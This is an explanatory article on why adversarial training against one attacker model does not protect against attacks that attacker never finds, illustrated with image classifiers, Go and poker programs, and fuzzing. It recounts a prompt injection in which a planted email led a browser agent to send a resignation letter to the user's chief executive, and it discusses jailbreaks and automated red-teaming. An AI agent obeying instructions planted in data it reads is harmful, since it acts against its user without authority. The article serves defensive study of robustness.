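# Why a defence trained against one attacker model does not cover the attacks that model never finds

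## Adversarial training and the attacker model

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a second program, called the attacker model, generates inputs designed to make the first model, the defender, fail. The training procedure then corrects the defender on those inputs. Developers first used the method on image classifiers and now also use it on language models, including agents that read email and browse the web for a user. The defender receives corrections only on attacks that the attacker model produced, so the training does not directly teach it to resist any others.

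### An altered photograph and a planted email

The best-known attack on an image classifier used a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on the classifier's scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but the classifier labelled the altered one a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

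Such a small change can have a large effect because many small effects add up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A photograph can easily contain a hundred thousand pixels, so the sum can grow a lot even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. To find the right direction for each pixel, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and its gradient shows which way to move each pixel to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues take a single step in that direction, a procedure they call the fast gradient sign method.

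Attacks on language models consist mostly of text. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that an automated attacker found against the agent in the company's Atlas browser. The attacker placed an email containing instructions for the agent in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and treated its instructions as authoritative. It sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI then used the exploit to train the agent further.

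A prompt injection is text, often hidden in data the model reads, that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose intentions the attack defeats. The user works against the developer in a jailbreak, whereas an outsider works against the user in a prompt injection. The damage from a prompt injection is more likely to be a leaked file or an unauthorised email than a harmful answer. The categories overlap somewhat, since some researchers also count a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions as a "direct" prompt injection.

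### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label, both drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of allowed changes. In most of the experiments, $S$ contains every change that shifts no pixel's value by more than a fixed limit. $L$ is the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average, and $\theta$ is the defender's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. The inner step, the maximum, keeps $\theta$ fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average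 loss on those worst cases.

The two steps alternate thousands of times. The training program takes a batch of images, uses the attacker to alter them against the current defender, and makes an ordinary training update on the altered images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut because it shows that, for smooth functions, an update computed at the true worst case reduces the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, because their networks are not smooth and their attacker finds only approximate worst cases. But they observed that the loss on adversarial examples still fell consistently.

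The formula requires the worst change in $S$, but for a large network nobody can usually be sure of having found it, so training uses the worst change a program can find. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random allowed change, takes many small gradient steps, and moves the change back into $S$ whenever a step leaves it. For handwritten digits, they ran 40 steps of 0.01 each, with changes limited to 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. For small colour photographs, they ran seven steps during training.

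Language-model training keeps the same two steps but replaces the loss with rewards. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a separate judge model scores from 0 to 1 how far the defender's reply fulfils a harmful objective. The attacker's main reward is that score, $A$, and the defender's reward is $1-A$. A defender that refused every request would do very well under this rule, so the researchers mix in harmless requests and reward the defender for answering them helpfully. The set $S$ now describes which text the attacker may write and where it may put it, instead of limiting pixel changes.

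Most of the method's history concerns the inner step. Early experiments with training on adversarial examples needed a slow optimisation to produce each one. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues was fast enough to generate fresh attacks against the current network throughout training, and the network's error on attacks of that type fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues supplied the general formula and a stronger, multi-step attacker. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions that drew offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. They tested the chatbot with these attacks but did not retrain it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report training one attacker with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement-learning stage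 of its recent production models. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip) of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.

### What can fill the inner step

The simplest attacker is a fixed list of attacks. Developers collect attacks that people have written or that older attack programs have generated, and they train the defender on them. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this as the typical basis of safety training for language models. Strictly speaking, this training has no inner maximisation, because the list stays the same however much the defender changes.

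A fixed optimisation procedure, such as either of the gradient methods above, responds to changes in the defender. It has no learned weights and its code never changes, but it uses the current defender's gradients, so the attacks it finds change as the defender trains. This works well on images but less well on text, where the attacker must choose among whole words or word fragments. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

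That difficulty is one reason to use a language model as the attacker. A prompted language model is an existing model that is instructed to write attacks but given no further training. In their simplest set-up, Perez and colleagues gave a model the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. In a more elaborate set-up, the prompted model sees the defender's replies and revises its attempts, still without changing its weights.

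A generator can also be trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights so that it becomes more likely to write the kind of attack that has succeeded before. Perez and colleagues trained one this way, with a reward based on a classifier's estimate of how offensive the chatbot's reply was. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Atlas. Before submitting an injection, this attacker could test it in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise it. The developer can then add the generator's output to the defender's training data.

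In co-training, or self-play, both models learn in the same run. Bullwinkel and colleagues update the attacker for a set number of steps while the defender's weights stay frozen, then swap the roles and keep alternating. They train the attacker separately first, because otherwise the defender tends to dominate. Each model then trains against a recent version of the other, and the attacker no longer gets any reward for an attack that the defender has learned to resist.

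### Four senses of "fixed"

The common objection that a defence faced only a "fixed" attacker in training can mean at least four things. The attacks themselves may be fixed, as in a list. The attacker's weights may be fixed, so that it writes new attacks but never gets better at writing them. Its architecture or method may be fixed: the type and size of network, the learning algorithm, the reward, or the search procedure. Finally, the threat model may be fixed, meaning the stated assumptions about what an attacker may change, what it may know and what resources it may use.

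| Attacker | Attacks | Weights | Architecture or method | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known attacks | fixed | none | fixed | fixed |
| Optimisation procedure | change with the defender | none of its own | fixed | fixed |
| Prompted language model | newly written | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Generator trained beforehand | newly written | fixed while the defender trains | fixed | fixed |
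| Co-trained attacker | change with the defender | change with the defender | fixed | fixed |

The bottom row may be confusing because a co-trained attacker's attacks and weights keep changing as the defender improves. "Fixed" here means that the rest of the attacker's setup stays constant for the length of a run. In a co-training run by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker was a Qwen2.5 model (an openly available family from Alibaba) with either 7 or 14 billion parameters. One learning algorithm updated it, and one judge, GPT-4.1, scored it against written rubrics. Its harmful objectives came from a single public dataset, and it could act on the defender only by sending text messages. Nothing the defender did could change any of this, though researchers could choose a different setup for the next run.

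The threat model determines which attacks are allowed, while the attacker's architecture and method affect which of those it is likely to find. An attacker that can only send text will never submit a doctored image, however long it trains. It may also never write some text attacks, but the threat model allows those, and a better search might find them.

Threat models for language models usually specify where the attacker can act. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives examples in which the attacker controls part of a local file, a banner on a webpage, the body of an email or the output of a tool. Threat models also specify what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and see the outputs (sometimes with the model's numerical scores, sometimes only the text).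 Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation is needed to break it.

### How researchers test a defence

A static attack is written in advance, without feedback from the defence under test. An adaptive attack changes in response to that defence. An automated adaptive attacker tries a candidate, observes the response and uses it to find a better one, often for many rounds. A human attacker can do this too, and can also read the paper that describes the defence to look for a way around it. A static test takes less effort to run and is easier to repeat, but a real attacker has no reason to stop after the first failure.

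A held-out attack is one that the developer kept out of training and used only for testing. It need not be adaptive, and can be an old string from a file. Held-out attacks also vary in how close they are to the training data. Wallace and colleagues trained a defender on the weaker half of a set of attacks from their attacker and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and one entire domain, software tasks in which the agent works with files and tools. The defender's success on the stronger half shows resistance to better attacks from the same attacker, but not to an attacker that uses different methods.

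The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which papers calculate in more than one way. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds, while OpenAI's announcement of the same work gives an average over all attempts. These rates can differ widely. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and the attacker can try 100 times on each test case, the rate per attempt is 5%, but the rate per test case is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. Another language model often judges whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Attackers can fool that model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

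## What a defence trained against a limited attacker guarantees

A defender that has finished adversarial training has a record against one attacker model. What the record implies about other attackers depends on the attacker model's reach, which is the set of attacks that it produces with non-negligible probability in a given training run. The argument for caution has four premises and a conclusion:

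1. Training corrects the defender's failures on the attacks that appear in training.
2. Only attacks within the attacker model's reach appear in training.
3. Training does not penalise the defender for failing against any other attack.
4. Real opponents can use attacks outside that reach.
5. Therefore, training does not guarantee that the defender will resist every attack a real opponent might use.

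### Objections to the premises

Training does not always fully correct even the failures it covers. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, against attackers built to beat it. With a modest amount of search, the retrained program usually beat the attacker it had just trained against, but its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though that attacker's strategy was weak by ordinary standards. The guarantee is therefore even more limited, because the defender may still lose to attacks that its training attacker can find.

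The reach can also grow during training, because an attacker that learns may come to produce attacks it would almost never have produced at the start. The same thing happens in fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checking whether any of them causes an error. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer adapts. Developers may also add attacks from other sources, such as human testers. The premise still holds if "reach" covers everything that any source was likely to produce over the whole run, but then the reach is hard to determine. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, note that an exact and efficient method for determining which code a fuzzer can reach would solve the general problem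 of verifying software. If the attacker is a language model, its reach also has no sharp boundary, because almost any text has some tiny probability of appearing.

A defender may still improve against attacks that training never penalised, because the same weights process every input and an update that corrects one failure also changes the response to other attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe a whole line of language-model defences built on this premise, in which training on varied attacks is expected to carry over to new ones. They consider the premise mistaken for training on fixed or weak attacks. In their view, only training that optimises the attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it optimised. The training objective does not require a defence to generalise at all, so how far it does so has to be tested by experiment.

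Finally, real opponents may be no more capable than the attacker model. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) discusses a company whose fuzzer helps to certify the security of medical devices. If the fuzzer finds nothing, that indicates the remaining risk only from attackers with a similar or weaker fuzzer and no more resources. An AI developer could likewise argue that few real opponents can match its computing budget. But an attacker with a smaller budget can still find different attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a competition collectively succeeded every time.

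### Why "not guaranteed" differs from "will fail"

Two defenders might each let attack A succeed 10% of the time, while attack B succeeds 10% of the time against one and 90% against the other. If training includes only attack A, both get the same score, and the developer cannot tell from it which one training has produced. The score therefore gives no guarantee against B, even for the defender that usually resists it.

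To show that a particular defence fails, somebody has to find an attack that works. Tseng and colleagues found one against their own program. After nine rounds of training, the program could beat all the attackers from those rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it at one search setting. This shows a failure only for that program, attacker and setting, but it is a reason to be suspicious of other defences trained in the same way, each of which needs its own test. The new attacker had more trouble when the program searched further before each move, so the training had provided some protection.

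A defence can therefore work well in practice without a guarantee, but the training result alone cannot show that it works against attacks that training did not include.

### How a limited attacker understates the loss

The gap between the training result and the true worst case follows from a short inequality. Let $S$ again be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and let $G$ be the part of $S$ within the attacker model's reach. For a defender $d$ and an attack $a$, let $L(d,a)$ be the average loss over the data, such as the attack success rate. Ideal training against $G$ selects the defender $d_G$ whose worst loss over $G$ is as small as possible. Then:

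$$\min_{d}\max_{a\in G} L(d,a)\;\le\;\min_{d}\max_{a\in S} L(d,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in S} L(d_G,a)$$

The left-hand side is the loss a developer would report after testing the trained defender against the attacker it was trained against. The middle quantity is the lowest worst-case loss that any available defender could achieve against the full set of attacks. The right-hand side is the trained defender's worst-case loss against that same set.

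To prove the left-hand inequality, take the defender that has the lowest worst loss over $S$. That loss is the middle quantity. Every attack in $G$ is also in $S$, so this defender's worst loss over $G$ cannot exceed the middle quantity. The left-hand side is the lowest worst loss over $G$ that any defender achieves, so it cannot exceed the middle quantity either. The right-hand inequality holds because the middle quantity is the lowest worst loss over $S$ that any available defender achieves, and $d_G$ is one of those defenders.

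Real training seldom finds the best possible defender against $G$, and a badly trained defender may have a reported loss above the middle quantity. But for any defender, however it was trained, the worst loss over $G$ is still at most the worst loss over $S$. Apart from measurement error, a test with the training attacker can therefore underestimate a defence's worst-case loss but cannot overestimate it.

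Suppose there are only three attacks, A, B and C, and training selects one of three defenders. The table gives the attack success rates and the worst rate for each possible reach.

| Defender | A | B | C | Worst of {A} | Worst of {A, B} | Worst of {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

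Training against A alone selects D1. The developer reports an attack success rate of 0.1, although B and C would each succeed at a rate of 0.9. If the attacker can also find B, training selects D2 and the reported rate rises to 0.2, but the true worst case remains 0.9 because of C. If the attacker can find all three attacks, training selects D3, and the reported rate and the true worst case are both 0.4. Someone who looked only at the reported rates would think that the defence was getting worse as the attacker found more attacks, even though the true worst case fell from 0.9 to 0.4.

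With ideal training, widening the attacker's reach can never lower the reported loss, for the same reason that the left-hand inequality holds. But it can raise or lower the true worst case. Suppose B and C succeeded against D1 at a rate of 0.6 instead of 0.9. Training would still make the same three choices, but adding B to the reach would raise the true worst case from 0.6 to 0.9, because training would choose D2 over D1, and D2 is weaker against C. The switch to D2 would still help against opponents who use B.

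Whether D1 is a bad choice depends on who attacks it. Suppose that a share $q$ of attempts use B or C and the rest use A. The average success rate against D1 is $0.1(1-q)+0.9q$, or $0.1+0.8q$, while the rate against D3 is always 0.4. D1 therefore does better when $q$ is below 0.375, meaning that more than 62.5% of attempts use A, the one attack that appeared in training. That may be reasonable to expect for a spam filter facing careless senders, but it is much riskier to rely on when opponents can try several attacks and keep the one that works.

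### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Game theory offers a way to measure the true worst case. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given fixed opponent. A player's exploitability is how much it can lose to a best response, compared with optimal play. For a player in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is:

$$v^{*}-\min_{b} v(\pi,b)$$

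Here $\pi$ is the player's strategy, $b$ is an opponent's strategy and $v(\pi,b)$ is the player's average score when playing $\pi$ against $b$. The value $v^{*}$ is the average score the player would get if both sides played optimally. To find the minimum exactly, a computer has to work through the whole game, which is impossible for many games that people play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Exploitability* that one two-player form of Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points.

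They instead trained an attacker. If one player's strategy never changes, finding a way to beat it is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker learns some strategy $b'$, which is only one of the strategies the minimum is taken over. The player therefore scores at least as high against $b'$ as against a best response. This makes the loss that $b'$ inflicts a lower bound on the exploitability, and the player may lose more against another strategy.

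Timbers and colleagues measured the gap in a simplified version of Texas hold'em, using opponents simple enough that the most they could lose was known exactly. A player that always calls can lose up to 2.33 big blinds per game, counting both seats. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.) The trained attacker won only 1.61, or 69% of that, while an older attack method built around a hand-written poker rule won 2.31. Against a player that acts at random, the trained attacker won 8.71 out of a possible 8.80, and the older method won 5.69. The older method did very well against the first player and poorly against the second because its rule assumes that the opponent will always call. Since each method gives a lower bound on how much a player can lose, an evaluator can use several and keep the highest result.

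A failed attack is harder to interpret. In the chess experiments, the trained attacker learned to beat a program saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won a game against these later versions and so had no successes to learn from. A stronger attacker might therefore have succeeded. Tseng and colleagues found a similar case in Go. Three of the programs from the middle of their training seemed relatively hard to beat, but the final attacker could beat all three. They concluded that the attackers assigned to those programs had got stuck on poor strategies.

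Low measured exploitability can come from a strong defender or a weak attacker. An upper bound on exploitability has to account for every allowed attack, including those no attacker has found. Certified defences can provide such a bound for some narrowly defined sets of attacks.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an attack is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one especially clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it succeeds. For a defence whose real opponents have limited resources, the amount of training needed may matter as much as the worst case. But this measurement applies only to the attack method the evaluator tried, and another method might need less training.

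### Attacks too rare to appear

An attacker model may be able to write an attack and still never write it during training. Suppose that it produces a certain attack with probability $p$ each time, independently of its other attempts. The chance that this attack appears at least once in $N$ samples is:

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $N$ is 100,000, the defender has about a 9.5% chance of encountering the attack at least once during training. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million samples. A single encounter may also help little, since it contributes to only one of a great many updates.

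The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from a test in which every attack fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no successes in $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$. This equals 0.05 when $p$ is approximately $3/N$, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. If the true success rate were higher than $3/N$, all $N$ attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients and warns that zero observed cases do not show that a treatment is free of the effect.

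For 100,000 failed attacks, the limit is 0.00003, or about one success in 33,000 attempts. The one-in-a-million attack is about 30 times rarer than that, so the test result does not rule it out. If a deployed system later received 10 million attempts with the same mix of attacks, that attack would appear about ten times.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognises every success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects, and Böhme similarly points out that software testing statistics cover only errors that the test can detect. If a judge model fails to flag certain harmful replies, a test may record no successes in 100,000 attempts even though some attacks worked.

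### Estimating how much is still unseen

A developer may also want to know whether the attacker model has more kinds of attack to offer. Ecologists face a similar question when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. A standard answer is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking. If $n$ is the size of the sample and $f_1$ is the number of species that appear in it exactly once, the estimated chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species is:

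$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The formula can be justified by removing one specimen from the sample and checking whether its species is missing from the rest. It is missing only if the species appeared exactly once, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ specimens. If species $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. This is also the expected total probability of the species unseen after $n-1$ draws, and one more draw makes little difference when $n$ is large.

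*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing. In one example, the widely used fuzzer AFL tested a library that reads image files, and each distinct path through the program's code counted as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

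AFL had not crashed the program at either point. Any future crash would therefore belong to a new species, so the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. The rule of three gives a much tighter bound on the chance of a crash, 3 divided by 63.6 million, or about 5 in 100 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, because it estimates how often the fuzzer is still producing new species.

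An AI developer could make the same calculation by sorting attacks into kinds. If an attacker model wrote 100,000 attacks and 50 kinds appeared exactly once, its next attack would have about a 0.05% chance of being a new kind. There could be one unseen kind or thousands, and the estimate doesn't measure how dangerous they are. The result also depends on how the developer defines a kind. A broad kind such as "role-play" could already have appeared and still include many attacks that the defender has never seen.

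Small estimates may be unreliable. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than $1/n$ for $n$ inputs. With 63.6 million inputs, this allows a typical error of up to about 125 in a million, far larger than the estimate of 7 in a million. The actual error may be much smaller, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that guaranteeing accuracy relative to the true value requires assumptions about the distribution. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) developed estimators with a mean squared error about 20% lower than Good-Turing's, but their method also assumes independent samples from an unchanging distribution.

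An attacker that learns does not satisfy that assumption, and neither does AFL, which reuses inputs that led to new paths. In tests on six programs, Böhme still found that the estimates became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs, partly because AFL's behaviour changed less and less over time. An attacker model that trains alongside a defender may keep changing, and an estimate from early in the run may then soon be out of date.

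### Why the estimates apply only to one attacker

More samples can make either calculation more precise, but the result still applies only to the attacker that produced them. Böhme gives the example of a phone app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. If the fuzzer cannot simulate a low battery, it will not find the flaw, even if it runs for a year and its estimate of the remaining risk falls towards zero. In *STADS*, he compares the problem to fishing with a net, which does not catch species smaller than its mesh.

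A narrow attacker can even produce the most reassuring estimate. Suppose an attacker model has learned to write only three kinds of attack and repeats each thousands of times. No kind appears exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that this attacker's next attack will be of a new kind, but another attacker's first attack might be of a fourth kind. Likewise, in the example with three defenders, a million attempts with A would reveal nothing about B's 0.9 success rate against D1.

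To apply the results to a real opponent, a developer has to know how the opponent's attacks differ from those of the attacker model. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the attacker model produces attack $a$, let $P(a)$ be the corresponding probability for the opponent, and let $F$ be the set of attacks that defeat the defender. If the opponent is never more than $c$ times as likely as the attacker model to produce any attack in $F$, adding up the probabilities gives:

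$$P(F)\le c\,Q(F)$$

Suppose 100,000 failed attempts have put an upper limit of 0.00003 on $Q(F)$. If $c$ is 10, the opponent's success rate is at most 0.03% per attempt, which may be acceptable. If $c$ is 1,000, the rate could be as high as 3%. If the opponent can use a successful attack that the attacker model never produces, no value of $c$ is large enough, and the test places no limit on the opponent's success rate.

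Opponents who learn from their attempts can make $c$ very large. Suppose someone finds the one-in-a-million attack, perhaps by reading about it online, and then uses only that attack. For that person $P(F)$ is 1, so $c$ has to be at least a million. Multiplying 0.00003 by a million raises the limit from the developer's test to 30. No probability can exceed 1, so the test no longer restricts this opponent.

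## Limits set by permitted moves, architecture and search method

Before training begins, a developer partly determines which attacks an attacker model can find by choosing what the attacker may change, what kind of program generates the changes, and how that program searches. The clearest evidence about these choices comes from image classifiers, because researchers can train a classifier against one kind of change and then measure its accuracy under many others.

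### Changes inside an epsilon-ball

In most image defences, the permitted set $S$ is an epsilon-ball, which contains every change $\delta$ whose size is at most $\epsilon$. Researchers measure size in several ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one value, the $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the $L_1$ norm is the total of all the changes. Limits on different norms permit different attacks. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows an attacker to shift every value by about 0.03, a total $L_1$ change of about 96, but not to change a single value from 0 to 1, an $L_1$ change of only 1.

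Rotating a photograph by a few degrees makes little difference to a person, but it can change many pixel values by large amounts, which puts the rotated image outside all three norm balls. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". It adds that adversarial training may also give no protection against an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the trained classifier's inputs.

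### Accuracy outside the ball

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested classifiers on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width. Their attacker tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, and kept any that caused an error. A handwritten-digit classifier adversarially trained inside an $L_\infty$ ball got 98.65% of unaltered images right, but only 1.20% under this attack, which was worse than the 26.02% achieved by a classifier with ordinary training. On the small colour photographs of the CIFAR10 dataset, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one under attack, with 6.02% against 2.80%.

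Neural networks can learn to resist rotations and shifts if training includes them. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, accuracy under the full search rose to 97.32% on digits and 69.17% on photographs.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, ran a broader test of 48 adversarially trained models against eight kinds of attack, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The six attacks they treated as unforeseen were $L_1$ changes, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, and artificial fog, snow and textured noise. Each attack's score measures a model's accuracy against the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, so a score of 100 means the two are equal.

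An undefended network scored 7.3 against $L_\infty$ attacks and averaged 14.0 against the six unforeseen ones. Training in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 4, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, raised these scores to 72.1 and 42.3. With a radius of 32, the $L_\infty$ score rose to 88.1, but the average for unforeseen attacks fell to 31.8. A developer who tested only with the training attack would have preferred the second defence, although it was weaker on average against the other six. Even so, it gave some protection against unforeseen attacks, since its average was more than twice the undefended network's. $L_2$ training gave more, with an average of up to 50.7.

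*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared several permitted sets, also on 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly. Under "Any of the five", an image counts only if the network withstood all five attacks on it ($L_\infty$, $L_2$, JPEG, warping and recolouring).

| Trained against | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Any of the five |
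|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| $L_2$ | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Warping | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Perceptual attack | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

The bottom row comes from training in a ball defined by neural network activations rather than pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues measured the distance between the internal activations that two images produce in a network, and permitted any change that kept this distance small. They checked the measure by asking people whether pairs of images differed. With one standard network, the distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack.

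Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as robustness to unforeseen attacks, because training used none of the five. But the perceptual ball contains most of what the narrower attacks can do, since nearly every image vulnerable to an $L_2$ or warping attack was also vulnerable to their strongest perceptual attack. The improvement therefore comes at least partly from a wider permitted set. The network was also far from robust within that set. It was trained against a faster, simplified version of the strongest perceptual attack, and the full version reduced its accuracy to 2.4%.

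These figures describe networks from 2017 to 2020, and current classifiers might score differently on the same tests. But researchers still train inside a single ball. The four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were all trained against $L_\infty$ changes of at most 4/255, and the reported robustness tests used the same limit. High accuracy inside one ball remains weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks. Other recent work looks beyond such balls. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tests whether detectors recognise adversarial patches that did not appear in training. *SPOOF* (2025) studies images that resemble no object but that classifiers label anyway, and describes modern models' behaviour on them as largely unexplored.

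### Conflicts between attack types

Training against every known type of change may not produce a model that resists them all, because resistance to one type can conflict with resistance to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that this conflict occurs in a simple classification problem.

In their problem, the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting $y$, but the sum of all $d$ is informative. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$, the sum has mean $200y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign equals $y$ about 97.7% of the time.

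Suppose an $L_\infty$ attacker may shift every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.04. It can move the sum by 400, which turns a typical $+200$ into $-200$, but it hardly affects the strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from $+1$ to $-1$, but it can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the $L_\infty$ attacker but fails against the $L_1$ attacker, and the reverse is true of a classifier that uses the sum.

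No other way of combining the features avoids this. For an input with the label $+1$, the $L_\infty$ attacker can shift the weak features until they look like those of a $-1$ input, while the strong feature still indicates $+1$. For an input with the label $-1$, the $L_1$ attacker can flip the strong feature, so that it indicates $+1$ while the weak features still indicate $-1$. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution but have different labels, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attackers, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, which is no better than always guessing the same label.

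Tramèr and Boneh measured a milder conflict on real photographs, which are not built this way. On CIFAR10, a network trained only against $L_\infty$ attacks resisted them on 71.0% of images, and a network trained only against $L_1$ attacks resisted those on 66.2%. If the two aims did not conflict, a single network could reach 66.2% against an attacker free to use either type. A network trained on whichever attack was stronger for each image reached 61.1%, about five percentage points short but much better than the 16.4% and 53.1% that the $L_\infty$-only and $L_1$-only networks reached against the same attacker.

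Part of the shortfall may come from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh give an example of networks trained against both $L_\infty$ changes and rotations. The rotated images have black pixels at their edges, so a program could look for those pixels and pass each image to a network trained against that type of attack. This would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attack types, but adversarial training did not find this solution.

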